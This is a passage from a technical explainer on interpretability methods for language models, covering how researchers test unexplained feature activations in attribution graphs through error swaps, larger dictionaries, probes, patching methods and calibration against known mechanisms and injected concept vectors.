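A researcher can change the prompt, rerun the original model and measure the feature's activation. This works even if every parent in the graph is an error node.

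The model refused a scrambled request for a program to search for passwords. A researcher could scramble a harmless request in the same way and compare how strongly the refusal features fire on each. If they fire just as strongly on the harmless request, the odd spelling is probably enough to activate them, but if they fire only on the harmful one, the model has probably recovered some of its meaning. Unscrambled versions of both requests would show how the features normally respond. The comparison needs many pairs of requests, because scrambling splits words into unusual tokens and a feature might respond to one of those tokens.

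This test can identify the words responsible for an activation without showing how they caused it. It can also miss a cause if either of two words alone would have been enough to produce the activation.

A feature that responds to changes in the text may still be an artefact. Its activation is a function of the text whether or not the model uses it, so even an artefact's activation will change when some words change. Olah's false feature, for example, responded reliably to the repeated point in the training data. To test whether the model uses a feature, one has to change the feature itself and see whether later computation responds as the feature's label predicts.

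### Swapping the errors

Changing the words shows that the activation depends on part of the prompt, but not whether the error node carries the relevant information. Replacing the error with its value from a matched prompt tests this more directly.

The matched prompt should have the same number of tokens, differ in as few words as possible, and not activate the feature. The researcher runs the model on it and records the error vectors at the relevant layers and positions. The researcher then substitutes these vectors for the originals in the first prompt's graph and keeps everything else fixed, including the attention patterns. Otherwise, a change in attention alone could reduce the contribution from 7 to 0.5, as in the attention example.

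Suppose the new error vectors contribute 0.5 units. The other inputs still add up to 3, so the total falls to 3.5, which is below the threshold, and the feature doesn't activate. The feature's activation on the first prompt therefore depended on something specific to that prompt in the original errors.

If the new errors contribute 6.8 units, the total is 9.8 and the feature stays on. The errors are then mostly background that both prompts share, and the difference lies elsewhere, although an error share of 70% would have suggested looking at the errors. If attention is similar on both prompts, we can also calculate the minimum size of that difference. The feature is inactive on the matched prompt although errors contribute 6.8 there, so its other inputs must total no more than −2.8. On the original prompt they total +3. Known features, biases or changes in attention must therefore account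 for a difference of at least 5.8 units, and the most likely candidate is an inhibitor that is active only on the matched prompt.

Intermediate results are harder to interpret. If the new errors contribute 3 units, the total is 6 and the feature still fires, but less strongly. In that case, the original errors supplied 4 units of prompt-specific input, but the feature would have fired without them.

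The reverse swap tests whether the errors are enough to activate the feature on the matched prompt. If the other inputs there also total 3, inserting the original errors raises the pre-activation from 3.5 to 10 and activates the feature. If the other inputs total −3.5, the original errors raise it only to 3.5, and the feature stays inactive.

Swapping errors can mislead because an error also corrects the dictionary's mistakes. Suppose a dictionary feature contributes 2 units that the model never wrote. The original error includes −2 to cancel them, but the error from the matched prompt may not. The 2 false units would then remain after the swap and could keep the feature being tested on.

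One way to check whether the dictionary's reconstruction error contributes to the feature's activation is to compare two swaps. The researcher first replaces the whole MLP output with the same output from another run, which is ordinary activation patching, and then swaps only the dictionary's reconstruction of that output. If the first swap turns off the feature and the second doesn't, the error probably matters.

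Marks and colleagues estimate how much error nodes affect the model's output by comparing the nodes' values on two contrasting prompts. Nobody seems to have published the same test for their effect on the input to a single feature.

### Retracing with other units

If the errors contain the cause, a different dictionary may be able to represent it. To keep the target the same, one computes the edges from the new dictionary's features to the target's original encoder vector. The total is still 10, so only the split between features and errors can change.

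If a larger dictionary's features contribute 6 of the 7 units that used to come from errors, the original dictionary was probably too small. If a dictionary of the same size with a different random start does equally well, the first one may have missed the concept by chance. If only neuron tracing finds a compact cause, the dictionaries may be dividing the computation badly. If no method finds one, the result is inconclusive, because the methods may all miss the same kind of cause.

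The new dictionary may also lack a counterpart of the target feature itself, but that is only weak evidence of an artefact.

If no suitable larger dictionary is public, training one takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100, and that training one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours.

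Larger dictionaries also tend to have narrower features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and features seemed to become less general as the dictionary grew. A new parent might therefore be a real concept that the smaller dictionary lacked, or a narrow pattern that happens to fit this prompt. Checking whether the parent also activates the target on new prompts can help distinguish these cases.

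### Looking inside the error

The most laborious test is to study the error vectors themselves. The simplest tool for this is a linear probe, a classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of a vector's entries. For the scrambled request, one could collect error vectors from many such requests and train a probe to predict which requests are harmful.

A successful probe shows that the errors contain information about harm, but not that the refusal feature uses it. To check whether it does, one can split the original error into a part along the probe's direction and a remainder. If the first part contributes 5.5 of the 7 units, the information about harm accounts for most of the error's contribution to the feature. If it contributes 0.2, the feature is responding to something else in the error.

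A probe can also succeed on its training prompts just because the space has many dimensions. In a space with d dimensions, a linear classifier can usually separate up to d + 1 points, whatever their labels. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so a probe trained on 2,000 prompts could fit random labels. To count as evidence, the probe has to work on new prompts, preferably ones with requests scrambled in a different way.

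One can train a small dictionary on the errors without choosing a label in advance. Engels and colleagues tried this for SAE errors, but their new SAEs left more than half of the variance unexplained. An SAE would also describe only what is in the error. To find its cause, one could train a second transcoder to predict the error from the MLP's input, so that the new features had incoming edges. The second transcoder might fail for the same reasons as the first, and a different architecture would then be a better choice.

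### What an intervention can confirm

Once these tests suggest a cause, the usual next step is to change it in the original model and see what happens. This is not straightforward for a CLT, because each feature writes to many layers.

Testing a feature by adding its decoder vector to the running model at every layer it writes to can count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature in layer 1 writes to layers 2 and 3. In the original model, part of layer 3's output may depend on layer 2's output. If a researcher changes layer 2's output and lets the model run, layer 3's output will already change. Adding the feature's layer-3 contribution as well makes the total change too large, and the excess can grow over many layers.

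Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers and start from the MLP outputs of the original run. At each layer in the range, they replace the feature's old contribution with the new one and hold the resulting MLP output fixed. After the range, the MLPs respond to the change as usual.

A null result may come from the choice of range and not from the circuit. Suppose feature A in layer 1 activates feature B in layer 3, which activates feature C in layer 8. If the range covers layers 1 to 5, suppressing A lowers B's activation, but the fixed MLP outputs at layers 3 to 5 overwrite most or all of B's effect on C. If the range ends at layer 2, the model can respond to the change in B, but A's own contributions to later layers stay at their old values.

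The other method, iterative patching, recomputes the features within the range so that they can respond to the change. It includes the indirect effects that constrained patching blocks. However, it requires encoding and decoding the features repeatedly, so reconstruction errors can cascade. Ameisen and colleagues consider it a less precise way to check the edges of a graph.

With either method, some effects are stronger evidence than others. Ameisen and colleagues note that an experiment with frozen attention is almost certain to confirm a direct edge. The edge measures how much one feature's decoder vectors add to another's pre-activation, and the experiment changes exactly those vectors. If a restored graph shows that parent P contributes 6 units to orphan T, and T drops by 6 units when a researcher switches off P, the result mainly confirms the arithmetic. More informative tests check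 whether changing something before P also changes T, or whether the change in T has the expected effects on later features and the output.

This applies to error swaps too. The drop from 10 to 3.5 is calculated in the replacement model and measures how specific the error is to the prompt. To learn how the original model would respond, one has to insert the new error into it and run the later layers.

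The rank correlation of 0.72 between graph influence and the effect of switching off features is encouraging, but it probably reflects some effects that were nearly guaranteed. Ameisen and colleagues used constrained patching from the feature's own layer to two layers later, so its direct effects on nearby features followed almost automatically. The figure is also an average over many features, so it can't be read as the probability that a particular edge is right.

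Their comparison of the original and local replacement models is a harder test because it includes indirect effects. One layer after a change, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the squared error was about 0.4. These figures are consistent with effects that are equally large in both models but point about 37 degrees apart, since 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. Across other layers and kinds of change, the similarity after one layer was about 0.6 to 0.8. Because the differences grow with distance, predictions about the next layer or two are much more trustworthy than predictions about the end of a long chain.

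Larger dictionaries didn't help. With the largest ones, the directions of the effects matched slightly less well and the sizes diverged more. Per-layer transcoders gave similar results for direction and had a lower squared error after one layer, but the largest ones accumulated error slightly faster after that. Better reconstruction may therefore leave fewer orphans without making the traces more faithful.

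Published interventions can also look more successful than they are. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features and chose the range of layers that had the largest effect. In their addition example, the results only roughly matched the predictions. For 36 + 59, suppressing a feature for the final 6 made Haiku answer 98, as if it had added the 9 to itself. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. Such results support the general structure of a circuit more than the exact size of each contribution.

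### Calibrating on known causes

These tests would be easier to trust if researchers knew how often they gave the right answer. Measuring this requires cases in which the cause is known independently of the tests.

Addition is useful because a researcher can run every problem in a small range. Ameisen and colleagues measured how features responded to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found many features that they had mislabelled when they relied only on ordinary passages of text. For example, they had labelled one feature as responding to sums that end in 5, but it was specific to adding a number that ends in 6 and a number that ends in 9. A researcher who relied on such a label could easily overlook the inputs that activate the feature. Labels for features related to refusal are probably even less reliable, because nobody can list every possible harmful request.

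Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* compares a CLT with an earlier study of GPT-2 small. The model has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found that particular MLP neurons promote years after the starting year and suppress years before it. Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 features, built a graph for the 1711 sentence and tested the influential features on other starting years.

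The features partly matched the known neurons. Several promoted later years, but some of the most influential ones hardly responded to the starting year. One still promoted 62 when the war began in 1790. Another affected the answer only when the starting year was 1711. Goodfire also found a feature that promoted even numbers after odd ones, and another that seemed to do the opposite of the task by promoting small numbers.

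These differences don't necessarily mean the CLT is wrong. Goodfire chose features from a single sentence, whereas the earlier study combined many. The measure of each feature's effect may also not transfer well to a CLT, whose features write to several layers. Goodfire also compared the features' effects on the output, not what activates them. The graph shows many features leading from the starting year to the end of the sentence, but Goodfire doesn't report those features' error shares.

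One could turn this into a test for orphans by adding up the inputs to the features that promote later years and measuring how much of the total traces back to the starting year. Changing that year in the sentence should change the features' activations. If their inputs came mostly from errors, swapping in the errors from a sentence with a different year would show whether the errors carry information about the year. Earlier work shows that the model uses the year, so not finding it would mean that the tracing had failed.

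A stricter test would use a model whose whole computation is known. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a way to compile human-readable programs into transformers, so that researchers can check interpretability methods against the original program. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) used four such transformers to test whether SAEs could identify the parts of the attention heads that the programs use. The transformers perform one task each: reversing a list, sorting it, sorting it by token frequency, and calculating how common a token has been so far.

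No published work seems to have tested attribution graphs on transformers compiled from a known program. One could train a transcoder on such a model and look for strongly active features with no traceable upstream cause. Because the program specifies every step, each of these features would either have a cause that the tracing missed or be absent from the program. The researcher could then check whether the six tests led to the right explanation.

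A method that works on compiled models may not work on trained ones, which are much less tidy. A method can also fail without producing any orphans, as when the CLT replaced the two steps of a hand-built circuit with a lookup table. A calibration should therefore count false causes as well as missing ones.

### Activations with no upstream cause

Both of these cases test whether tracing finds a cause that exists. Researchers also need cases with no cause in the prompt, to check whether the tests falsely report one. They can create these cases by adding a vector to the model's activations while it runs. The vector activates some features, and no token or earlier feature accounts for their activity.

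*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published by Anthropic in 2025) used this method to test whether models can report on their own internal states. Lindsey injected vectors for known concepts and found that models could sometimes notice and name the concepts. The experiment created the kind of activation needed for calibration, although it was not about circuit tracing.

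If a researcher injects a vector into the residual stream between layers, no node in the graph represents it. The edges into an affected feature then sum to less than its pre-activation, which the first test should reveal. If the researcher adds the vector to an MLP's output and counts it as part of that output, it becomes part of that layer's error node.

Suppose an injected vector supplies the 7 units in the running example. The same text run without the injection is an ideal matched prompt. Swapping in the error from that run at the injected layer would remove the vector and nothing else there. No transcoder of any size should be able to explain the missing input, since nothing in the MLP's own input predicts it. If retracing with a larger dictionary seemed to find a cause in the prompt, that cause would be false. A probe or SAE trained on errors could still identify the injected concept,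 so one can sometimes learn what an error contains even when it has no upstream cause.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) comes closest to this kind of test. It injected vectors for 500 concepts into Gemma3-27B, mostly at layer 37 of 62, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. It then used transcoder features to study how the model detected the injection. Features it calls evidence carriers, in the layers just after the injection, responded to the change and suppressed later "gate" features that otherwise promote the answer "No".

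An evidence carrier would probably look like an orphan to someone who didn't know about the injection. The "Yes" answer would be hard to trace too, because it depends partly on gate features being inactive, and an ordinary graph omits inactive features. Different concepts activated different evidence carriers but led to many of the same gates. Repeating the experiment with one concept would therefore give a poor idea of how varied the orphans could be.

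Attention also matters here. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept vector at one of ten token positions and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". They studied the model's own attention heads because transcoder features might not match the model's computation exactly. Averaged over several ways of labelling the positions, three models named the correct position 44% to 66% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Random vectors of the same size did not have this effect.

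Since the text was identical with and without the injection, Zou and colleagues could copy the outputs of individual heads from one run to the other. They found 32 heads in the middle layers that influenced whether the model reported a change at all. In a later layer, one or two heads helped select the position, and these attended mainly to the token after the injected one. When they redirected this attention to a different position, the model's answer tended to follow, though less reliably in Gemma. A graph with frozen attention patterns would not explain how the position was selected.

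Asking the model what caused the activation is an unreliable test. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that large open models could detect that a concept had been injected without reliably identifying it. Their wrong guesses were often common, concrete words such as "apple". Some features that respond to an injection may likewise indicate that something is unusual but carry little information about the concept.

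None of these studies seems to have tested whether tracing can tell an injected cause from one it has missed. An injection strong enough for the model to report may also imitate an ordinary orphan poorly, because it can push later layers into states absent from the dictionary's training data. The dictionary's reconstruction errors in those layers would then grow too, so the injected vector would no longer be the only untraceable input. A better calibration would start with injections just strong enough to turn on one feature, and mix the resulting activations with others whose causes are known. The researcher running the tests shouldn't know which are which.
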